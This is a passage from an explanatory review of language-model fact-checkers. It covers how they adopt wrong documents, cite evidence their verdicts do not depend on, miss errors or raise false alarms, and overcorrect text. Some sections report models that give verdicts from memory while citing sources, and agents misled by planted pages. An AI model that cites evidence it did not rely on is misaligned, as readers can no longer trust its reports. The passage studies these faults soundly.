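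Plausible errors got through most easily. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 20 mg, and the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o rejected documents that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted one that gave 45 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" for the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". So the model's trained knowledge filters out absurd errors, and those that remain are also hard for a human reader to spot.

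Wu and colleagues also found that the lower the probability a model had assigned to its first answer, the more often it switched to the answer in the document. This is reasonable, but it makes the checker most likely to accept a document's errors about obscure facts. Those are probably also the facts the writer most often gets wrong and for which good pages are hardest to find.

These six models are out of date, but the newer results look similar. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), models answered questions from a supplied text that was sometimes wrong. When the text was wrong, a Qwen model gave a wrong answer without warning on 69.2% of the items and a Llama model on 26.4%. The gap between models is as wide as it was in 2024, so we can't assume that a rate measured on one checker applies to another.

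### One wrong summary among right records

In ClashEval the model sees one document and can fall back only on its training. A search usually returns several pages, so the correct ones might outweigh a wrong one. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks built on invented records such as ledgers, rosters and shipping logs, so the model can't answer from its training. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the answer, Brindle Components, but no single document states it. Each task was run twice, and the only difference here was that the second collection also contained a short trade review naming another supplier, Orison Fabrication.

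| Model | Accuracy without the wrong document (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

One wrong page lowered these models' scores by between 66 and 88 points. GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one truthful record in every run, but it stopped sooner, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and gathered a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. In a few runs that the researchers read closely, the agent gave the false answer even though it already had records that refuted it.

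These drops are larger than a checker should expect on the open web, because the test states the false answer in a plain sentence, while the true one has to be assembled from several records. When the researchers replaced one chain with a report that gave the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% in the baseline run to 63%. When they skipped the search and gave it every relevant record along with the false summary, it scored 91%. The model could therefore do the reasoning, and it failed mostly because it accepted the first direct answer and stopped looking.

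Many of the claims a checker needs to verify are totals, rankings, firsts, or statements that somebody met every condition. Primary records seldom state such a conclusion in one sentence, but secondary pages do, and some of those pages are wrong.

### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

A checker can also fail by relying too little on its sources, deciding on a verdict from what it learned in training and adding a citation afterwards. An ordinary accuracy score won't show this, because the verdict may be right even if the checker didn't use the source.

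Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, separate the two by taking the evidence away. The model receives a claim and a list of sentences. It answers that the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information, and it cites the sentences it used. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, for four rounds. A checker that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" as soon as that evidence has gone. With $a_0$ for the accuracy of the first verdicts and $a_r$ for the accuracy after $r$ deletions, the share of accuracy that survives is

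$$g_r = \frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

and here a low value is good. The table shows results on FEVER, a large collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia.

| Model | Accuracy of first verdict (%) | Share kept after one deletion (%) | Share kept after four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 56 | 32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25 | 2 |
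| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 89 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7 | 1 | 0 |

After the sentences it had cited were removed, the untrained Llama model still gave more than half of its correct verdicts. Some of these verdicts were justified, because a document often contains several sentences that support a claim, and a model that cited only one of them can cite another in the next round. This explanation is less convincing by the fourth round, when Llama still kept about a third of its accuracy and GPT-4o-mini a fifth. Models can also easily judge Wikipedia facts from memory, though *(Fact) Check Your Bias* found that a similar Llama model could judge about half of another set of claims without any evidence.

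Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, raised accuracy to 96.2%, the highest in the table, but made the model's answers depend far less on the evidence. Its citations were therefore the least meaningful of any checker in the table. Deng and colleagues explain that the standard examples always include the evidence, so training never penalizes the model for answering from memory. The model may also have learned that "not enough information" is never the right answer, because the examples left that label out.

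REAL, the researchers' remedy, trains the model on every claim twice, once with the full set of sentences $S$ and once with the evidence removed, $S_{\text{abl}}$. For a claim $c$ with correct verdict $l^*$ and evidence $E^*$, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S_{\text{abl}})$$

where NEI stands for "not enough information". The first term rewards the right verdict when the evidence is there, and the second rewards abstaining when it isn't. After this training, almost no verdicts outlived their evidence, and accuracy on FEVER hardly changed. On Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after standard fine-tuning. This looks like the cost of strictness when evidence is fragmentary, as it usually is after a web search. The models are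 small and not recent, and the same test on a current large model might look better.

These results are compatible with ClashEval, where models followed documents too readily, because ClashEval gives the model a contrary answer while evidence ablation leaves it without any answer. A model can follow a page that contradicts its training and still fall back on that training when the page doesn't address the point. When such a model is used as a checker, a wrong page can overturn a true claim, and an irrelevant page can end up cited for a claim that came from the model's training.

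### Full Fact's two trials

Full Fact ran two trials of commercial chatbots in 2026. The first came close to a checker's job, though neither tested a full search and revision loop. From February, whenever reporters were about to publish a fact check, they wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. They asked again after the article came out.

In the first five months they found 39 major errors. This is a count, not a rate, and the claims had already misled people. Many of the errors concerned images. Most of the models mistook an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight for a real one, and Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. In other cases, Grok treated an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence for a political claim, the same mistake as in the MeTV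 case, and a Gemini model attributed statements to the City of York Council that the council had never published.

The answers often improved once Full Fact's articles were online. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right. But two Gemini models still gave wrong information about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly said he was not mayor of New York.

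OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its API instead of the consumer product, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and told Full Fact that the claims were "consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. These are fair points about what ordinary users would see. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when most of the fact checks were presumably already online, so the retest doesn't show how the newer model would have handled the claims when they were fresh. It is useful for a model to find and cite a published fact check, but it can't do that for a claim nobody has checked yet.

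Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the second trial, which dealt with everyday facts. For ten weeks from mid-July, the charity asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day. Staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. The errors came mostly from sources that were out of date or about something else. Models presented old figures as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying in all four nations. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

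Asking the same question daily exposed a fault that a single test would have missed. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they gave 2022. The right answer hadn't changed, so something in the system must have varied, perhaps the pages it retrieved or whether it searched at all. A checker with this fault could rewrite a sentence one day and accept the same sentence the next.

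### Circular sources

Evidence is circular when it comes from the claim it is supposed to test. The claim may have been copied from one page to another, or the page may come from a language model trained on much the same material as the model being checked. In both cases the checker finds agreement that adds no information.

A little arithmetic shows how much this costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a page has a fact wrong, and $c$ the chance that a second page simply copied the first. If pages that don't copy make their errors independently, the chance that both are wrong is

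$$c\,p + (1-c)\,p^2$$

If $p$ is 10%, two independent pages are both wrong 1% of the time. If half of all second pages are copies, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, which halves the benefit of looking at a second page.

Chinese search results suggest that the problem is serious for false claims. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three search engines, three language models and three AI search summaries on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs. For the search engines, the first result that took a side was right more than 88% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 32% to 45% of the time when it was no. Using the majority of the first three such results made almost no difference to the "no" questions.

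Checking a false claim amounts to asking a question whose answer is no. On these figures, the top search results were usually wrong about the false claims a checker needs to catch, and reading three results was no better than reading one. Pages that copy each other would produce this pattern, but may not fully explain it. Language models answering without search also did better on "yes" questions (above 77%) than on "no" questions (below 65%), so a general leaning towards yes must play some part. Models also labeled the search results, and their labels matched human judgment on 80% of a sample.

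Machine-written sources are harder to count. According to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?*, confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of the fact checks it published during a study of material from January 2025 to March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. That figure reflects what the charity chose to investigate, so it doesn't measure the share of the web, or of checkers' citations, that is machine-written. The fake articles that Gemini cited about King Charles show that such pages do reach the evidence, but not how often.

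Even when no source is invented, two checkers may also consult the same one, such as a Wikipedia article, and so have only one source between them. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on current news from six BBC regional services. Only one of the services publishes in English, but nine of the ten domains the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most of all.

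People can also plant false pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that defenses before and after the research stage made agents adopt planted conclusions less often but did not prevent this entirely.

### Choosing better sources

One remedy is to limit the checker to sources that somebody trusts. RARR already allows this, since users can restrict its search to a chosen collection. The gains can be very large. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models received summaries of articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. The best setup reached a macro F1 score (the F1 averaged over the possible verdicts) of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. But the summaries came from finished fact checks, so a model that received the right one mostly had to repeat a journalist's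 verdict. Providing these summaries is a good way to apply existing fact checks to recurring claims, but the result is weak evidence of how a checker would do on a new claim with only a list of respectable websites.

A trusted list also removes only false pages, and official pages go out of date like any others. Such a list wouldn't have helped with *In the Heat of the Night*, because MeTV's website is an excellent authority on what MeTV shows.

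A checker also can't safely judge a page's trustworthiness by how it looks. *DRNOISE* presented the same false answer in three kinds of source. GPT-5.4 abandoned a correct answer in 54.3% of cases when the false one appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it appeared in a trade review and 82.7% when it appeared in an official audit report. The forum post misled the model less often, but the ordinary trade review misled it about as often as the audit report.

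Checking dates is the natural remedy for outdated pages. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, has called on AI companies to have their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change, TRT Haber reports. The checker would record when each page was written, identify facts that can change, such as a benefit rate or an officeholder, and look for a newer source. This should catch the old asylum rate and the wrong prime minister. However, many web pages carry no reliable date, and the newest page isn't always the best. In RARR's example about peaches, the newer article was probably the wrong one. Neither of Full Fact's trials tested a date check, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

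Users can also tell the checker to be more careful. A general instruction to verify what it retrieved raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tasks with a wrong summary from 12% to 28%. Instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64% and 67%. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing exactly how the tasks would mislead the model, so the higher figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get. Still, "find the records behind the summary" is good advice for checking in general, and it takes only one line in a prompt and some extra searches.

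### Asking for confirmation, or declining to decide

Requiring a second source helps only if the source is independent, and few systems test for that. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a system that chooses among Wikipedia, research papers, fact-checking sites, social media, Reddit and the general web, and can search specifically for counter-evidence. The system labels each excerpt by stance and credibility, then separately scores how likely the claim is to be true and how well the evidence supports that judgment. If the support is too weak, it splits the claim and searches again. The researchers report gains of 4 to 24 points over rival methods, with the largest gains on claims surrounded by misleading pages.

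Using varied sources makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a rumor can spread from social media to a news site and then to Wikipedia. The system's training also rewards each new piece of evidence, up to four per search, regardless of whether two pieces share an origin. Adding documents has mixed results. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four more documents per question, the models followed the wrong document less often, but their accuracy fell and they gave more answers that matched neither that document nor their first answer.

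A checker can also abstain, which in a search and revision loop means leaving the text alone and marking the claim as unresolved. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute compared chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about British public services with official sources and found that the models rarely answered that they didn't know. Telling a model to abstain isn't enough to fix this, at least for small ones. The title of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* suggests that the instruction fails when the supplied text is misleading, which makes sense because such text looks like sufficient evidence.

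Frequent abstention can also do very little to improve the accuracy of the answers a system does give. In the Chinese study, Qwen-Max declined to answer 57.3% of the questions. It was right on 78.9% of the rest, the highest rate among the nine systems, but the lowest was 73.2%. Across all questions, Qwen-Max was right on only 33.7%, compared with 61.6% to 71.8% for the search engines. It must have declined many questions that it would have answered correctly.

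Reporting the conflict is a milder form of abstaining, and probably a better one for a checker. *Don't Pick a Winner* has the model state what the text says, what the model has learned, and whether the two disagree. Of the wrong answers that remained, 49.7% with Qwen and 38.3% with Llama came with a warning of a conflict. When the supplied text was wrong and the model flagged a conflict, the part drawn from what it had learned contained the right answer 63.6% of the time with Qwen and 43.8% with Llama. A reader who sees both versions has a chance of picking the right one, whereas an automatic reviser would have given only the version from the text.

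When sources disagree, the answer sometimes depends on a definition or place that the question didn't specify. *ConflictScore* (2026) points out such conflicts to models and has them rewrite their answers. Rewriting produced a modest net gain in correct answers across the four models tested, but it also made some right answers wrong, particularly when most of the evidence from the search was misleading.

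## Missed errors and false alarms

A checker that has the right page must still decide whether the page supports the claim. Most adjustments that make it miss fewer errors also make it raise more false alarms.

### From evidence to a verdict

The simplest checker is a general language model with a prompt. It reads the claim and the evidence, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict such as "supported". Other checkers return a number. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, estimates the probability that a document supports a claim, and the user sets the cutoff above which a claim passes. A higher cutoff lets fewer wrong claims through but rejects more correct ones. A prompted model also has an implicit cutoff, which depends on how it interprets "supported", and a different prompt can shift it.

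Some systems combine several verdicts. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a commercial checker that their company, Genstrata, sells. It breaks a claim into parts and puts closed questions about each part to two fast models from different providers. A slower third model also reads the claim unless the two fast ones are both confident that the evidence supports it. The system starts at even odds and updates them with each answer:

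$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim supported})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim not supported})}$$

The ratio is how many times more often that answer would come up for a supported claim than for an unsupported one. If two favorable answers each had a ratio of 4 (a made-up figure), they would raise the odds that a claim is supported from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. GauntletScore caps each ratio so that no single answer dominates, and it ignores a contradiction unless two models report it. The two-model rule protects correct claims but can miss an error that only one model noticed.

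### Checking can be harder than writing

The case for model checkers often rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and treats a problem as a list of constraints, so that a wrong answer violates at least one and draws the model's attention to that constraint. In support, it notes that most people believe P ≠ NP (the conjecture that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve) and that language models are aligned with most people. This is a poor argument because the conjecture concerns problems with a fast and exact checking procedure, which a language model reading a paragraph doesn't have.

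But thinking in terms of constraints helps explain why a checker might lean towards accepting answers. It can reject an answer after finding one violated constraint, but it has to check all of them to accept the answer safely. If it stops early, it will tend to pass whatever it hasn't examined.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A search and revision loop usually handles text that is much more like the essay than like a solved Sudoku, which is easy to check.

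*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested the assumption on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. This result may be worse than it sounds, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right but only a quarter of four-option questions. The models also accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. Their verdicts improved when the prompt included a rubric listing explicit criteria for judging the solution.

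Models can also miss bad reasoning when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* gave reasoning models math solutions that reached the correct answer but contained an elementary flaw, such as a missing premise or a circular argument. The models' accuracy in grading these was up to 49% lower than their accuracy in solving problems, while human graders showed no such drop. The models likely work out the answer themselves, see that it matches, and don't check the reasoning. The equivalent mistake in fact-checking is to accept a true sentence whose citation doesn't support it.

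Small errors in ordinary text, such as news summaries, are easy to miss. Hobbs and Hinson's test included long articles with summaries that were mostly right but had one wrong detail, like a wrong time or two sides swapped. One of the fast models judged each summary as a whole and caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it could check a summary one sentence at a time. Splitting text seems to help here, although the earlier experiments suggest that it can also create false alarms.

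The timing of a check also seems to matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analyzed the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It cites earlier work in which most checks of a finished solution restated the original answer, whether or not it was right. Checks in the middle of the reasoning were about three times as common, and the corrections they produced were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced. Checks during the reasoning still miss many errors. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a checker that worked during the reasoning found a violation in 22% to 72% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, depending on the model.

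### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested checkers on a task where they would nearly always find support if they looked only superficially. For a public benchmark, AI agents had run experiments and written 135 research papers, of which only 21 passed an integrity check by another model. The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and tried to trace each to the agent's result files. They excluded 45 that weren't results. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result but not the other 53.

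Only six of those 53 numbers had no source in the files. The other 47 appeared in the files but described something other than what the paper claimed. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the files gave that value for a baseline run. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, which appeared in the files only as a running time in seconds. A test that only searched the files for each number accepted between 87% and 95% of the untraceable numbers, so such a search is not an adequate check.

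The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written labeling guide, the passage containing the number and the three closest matches from the files. The model recognized about 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, all of which were real numbers from the wrong place.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a strict checker that uses fixed rules and no language model. It looks for entries in the files that match the number, then scores how well the words around the number in the paper match the labels on each entry:

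$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n\,u}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of distinct words around the number in the paper, $k$ is how many of those also appear in the entry's labels, and $u$ is the number of distinct words in the two places combined. In one paper, the "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 matched an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

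A number can also match a plausible label by chance. The checker therefore also scores ten decoys, copies of the claim with slightly altered values, and certifies the number only if it outscores all ten. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

This checker certified only 7 of the 53 untraceable numbers. But it also certified only about a third of the traceable ones, after the researchers corrected for how they had drawn the sample. On papers held back for the final test, more than half of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable. A system that treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore flag more right numbers than wrong ones.

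The strict checker looks less favorable to a reader who sees only the accepted numbers. On the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 89% of what each checker accepted was traceable. The model accepted 102 numbers and the rules accepted 57, so the rules let through fewer wrong numbers largely because they let through fewer numbers overall. The two worked best together, since 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

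The sample covers only 18 papers, and the researchers designed the rule-based checker themselves. The model had access only to the matches the checker found, and it might have done better with all the files. Even so, this is good evidence on a current model, because two annotators independently labeled part of the sample and agreed on 94% of it.

### Two checkers on the same text

Checkers can disagree widely when they read the same claims and evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a feature that combines Reddit comments into a single reply. The researchers split replies into claims and had two checkers judge 2,000 of the claims. For each claim, the checkers read the comments the reply quoted, then other comments it listed as sources, and finally similar comments that the search had retrieved but the reply hadn't used.

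A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck found no support at any of these levels for 28.8% of the claims, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both found none for 8.7%, so MiniCheck flagged about four fifths of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged, and many others. This suggests that they differ mostly in strictness. But they also disagreed about which claims were doubtful, particularly when the evidence was indirect. Goyal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.42 for quoted comments and only 0.09 for comments that the reply hadn't used.

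Nobody labeled these claims by hand, so the true rate of unsupported claims is unknown. Claims that paraphrase several comments at once are hard for any checker, and MiniCheck may have flagged many that a careful reader would accept. Goyal and colleagues don't treat either figure as the true rate, but they are more confident in the ordering of topics, since both checkers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

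Newer models also disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the agents' papers using the benchmark's instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. Differences between the models may not fully explain it either, because the two ran in different software with different access to files. In either case, a pass rate such as 20% depends heavily on which judge did the grading, and regrading with the same judge won't reveal this.

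### Current scores on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact is the main public benchmark for this kind of verdict. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes it as a test of whether a given document supports a statement. It doesn't test the search or whether the document is true. The benchmark combines 11 human-labeled collections with a total of 29,320 claims. Each system gets a balanced accuracy score on each collection, and the leaderboard averages the 11 scores.

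The table gives the leading systems as of November 15, 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson report them. GauntletScore's own result comes from their paper.

| System | Average (%) | News summaries, AggreFact-CNN (%) | Expert questions, ExpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
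| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |

The five systems below GauntletScore are "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities and don't generate text. Several companies released models of this type in 2026. The order of the systems means little, because the 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide and the whole table spans one point. GauntletScore has a larger lead on news summaries, but that collection has only 57 unsupported claims.

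MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version, from 2024, scores 77.4% on this benchmark. The best published average has risen by only about two points in two years, while language models improved greatly at other tasks. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the human labels or from claims on which reasonable readers differ. Every system in the table scores around 60% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

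Hobbs and Hinson have a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't rerun their system because its code and the models inside it are secret. But they fixed the design before the test, ran it once, and published a verdict for every claim so that others can check the score. Unusually, their paper also breaks the average down by kind of mistake. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the slower general model on its own scored 79.6% and GauntletScore 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The general model missed 20.5% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 20.3% of the supported ones, while GauntletScore missed 22.5% and wrongly rejected 17.5%. These differences don't show in the average, but they give a user who cares more about one kind of mistake a reason to choose between the two.

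### When most claims are right

Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong claims equal weight, but in most texts the right ones far outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that a checker has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, which would be far better than the averages in the table. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong claims, but also 49 of the 980 right ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

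With $w$ for the share of claims that are wrong, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{(1-m)\,w}{(1-m)\,w + f\,(1-w)}$$

If errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct much more than reducing misses does. In the example, halving the miss rate raises this share from 27% to 28%, while halving the false alarm rate raises it to 42%. The share depends even more on how many claims in the text are wrong than on the checker's accuracy. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, 82% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

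In Hobbs and Hinson's results, GauntletScore catches 90.8% of the unsupported claims in RAGTruth, the largest collection in LLM-AggreFact, and wrongly rejects 15.1% of the supported ones. About 8% of RAGTruth's 16,371 claims are unsupported, so GauntletScore produces roughly 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms. Only about a third of its flags are correct. One of the fast models, used alone, has a lower balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, but nearly half of its flags are correct. The leaderboard could easily mislead anyone choosing a checker for text that is mostly correct.

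Whether 27% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. An editor can check the 67 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 errors with much less work. An automatic reviser that acts on every flag would rewrite 49 correct claims to repair at most 18 wrong ones.

The claims that pass can also be useful. In the example, 933 claims pass and only two of them are wrong, so the share of right claims rises from 98% to 99.8%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use this improvement to measure how much a checker is worth. In their setup, the writer keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. They define

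$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{writer's accuracy}$$

In the example the gain is only 1.8 percentage points, because the writer had little room to improve. If 200 of the claims had been wrong, the same checker would have produced a gain of 17.4 points. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found consistently higher gains on mathematical and logical tasks than on others. That is discouraging for fact-checking, because a model can't derive a date of birth the way it can rework a logic puzzle.

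### Catching more and inventing more

CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find faults in ChatGPT's code, was an early example of the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. OpenAI paid people to insert bugs into code and describe them, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers then generated many critiques of the same code and chose among them with a score that included a bonus for each problem a critique pointed out. Raising the bonus favored longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, so its error rates are out of date, but a user of any current checker still has to choose between missing more errors and getting more false alarms.

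Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this trade-off with two looser settings of their rule-based checker. On the held-back papers, switching from the strict setting to the loosest raised the share of traceable numbers that were certified from 34% to 55%, while the share of certified numbers that were traceable fell from 95% to 89%. The loosest setting also certified 8.7% of deliberately wrong values, up from 1.3%, so it would be risky to use on a paper whose author might have made up some numbers.

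Newer evidence from code shows that checkers can be far too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that test whether an AI agent has completed its task. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. In most cases where a valid solution wasn't accepted, the program explicitly failed it rather than crashing or giving no verdict. On average, the programs accepted 40.2% of valid solutions on code tasks, compared with 79.2% on tasks about calling software tools. Recent models had the same fault. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs let through none of the benchmark's deliberate attacks but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

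A rule that sounds sensible can still raise more false alarms than it catches errors. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On the full benchmark, it caught 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones, nearly four false alarms for every error caught. Balanced accuracy would barely reflect this difference, because the benchmark has far more supported claims than unsupported ones and the rule rejected about the same proportion of each.

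A better checker can reduce both missed errors and false alarms, but changing a checker's strictness only reduces one while increasing the other. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested several levels of strictness on models that checked their own answers. Stricter checks flagged more wrong answers but also more right ones. At every level, the corrections that followed broke more answers than they fixed.

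### Why some checkers accept too much and others flag too much

The table reports the main results in the same terms. Each row compares the checker's verdicts with known answers, but the tasks differ, so the results can't be used to rank the checkers.

| Checker and task | Wrong items passed (%) | Right items rejected or not certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, numbers in papers | 36 | 5 |
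| Strict rules, numbers in papers | 13 | 61–66 |
| One fast model, LLM-AggreFact | 33 | 11 |
| GauntletScore, LLM-AggreFact | 23 | 18 |
| Programs by 19 models, *VerifierBench* | 4–21 | 30–79 |

The models that read and judged claims mostly erred by accepting wrong ones, as *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found, while the programs and fixed rules mostly erred by rejecting correct work. This is probably because a model reading a fluent claim beside a related page objects only if it notices something wrong, whereas a program accepts a solution only if every condition in its code holds. The model therefore passes any error it overlooks, and a single unnecessary condition is enough to make the program reject valid work. The strict checker for numbers works like the program, since it approves only when the labels match.

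Instructions can push a model toward either false alarms or missed errors. A model asked to find errors may report some that aren't there, while one asked to help with a text may raise hardly any objections. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements based on exam questions. The models generally objected less when a student or professor asked for reading material related to the statement than when the prompt asked directly whether it was true. About a third of the replies to requests for reading contained no objection. Models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. A checker's prompt is therefore probably safest when it asks for a verdict on each claim and doesn't mention who wrote it.

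*Variation in Verification* tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks of math, knowledge and reasoning. Checkers recognized right answers more reliably when the problem was easy, which suggests that hard problems produce more false alarms. They also caught weak writers' errors more easily than strong writers' errors. A checker that once performed well may therefore miss more errors after the writer improves, because the remaining mistakes are more plausible. A checker is also more likely to miss errors when it is the same model as the writer or closely related to it, since the two may share a mistaken belief.

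Missing context can cause both missed errors and false alarms. Claims cut from their passage, discussed earlier, more often passed when they should have failed. *Catch It Where It Happens* warns that in mathematics, a checker without the problem's context may instead reject a step that holds under the problem's assumptions. For example, $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ is wrong in general but right if the problem states that $x$ is positive.

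## Overcorrection and other damage done by edits

In the search and revision loop, the reviser acts on verdicts immediately, so a wrong verdict harms the text. Even when the verdict is right, the reviser can do damage by changing unrelated words, or by correcting a fact without revising the reasoning that relied on it.

RARR's main protection against needless edits is its agreement model. The edit model runs only if the agreement model detects a conflict between the passage and a retrieved excerpt. Gao and colleagues tested RARR without this check, so that it revised the passage after every excerpt it retrieved. In the starfish passage mentioned earlier, this version replaced ocean currents with ballast water, although the sentence quoted from the cited page doesn't mention the starfish. The original passage had also contradicted itself by calling the starfish native to the reef and then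 explaining how it was introduced there. The edit kept the contradiction and added an unsupported claim with a citation to a respectable source.

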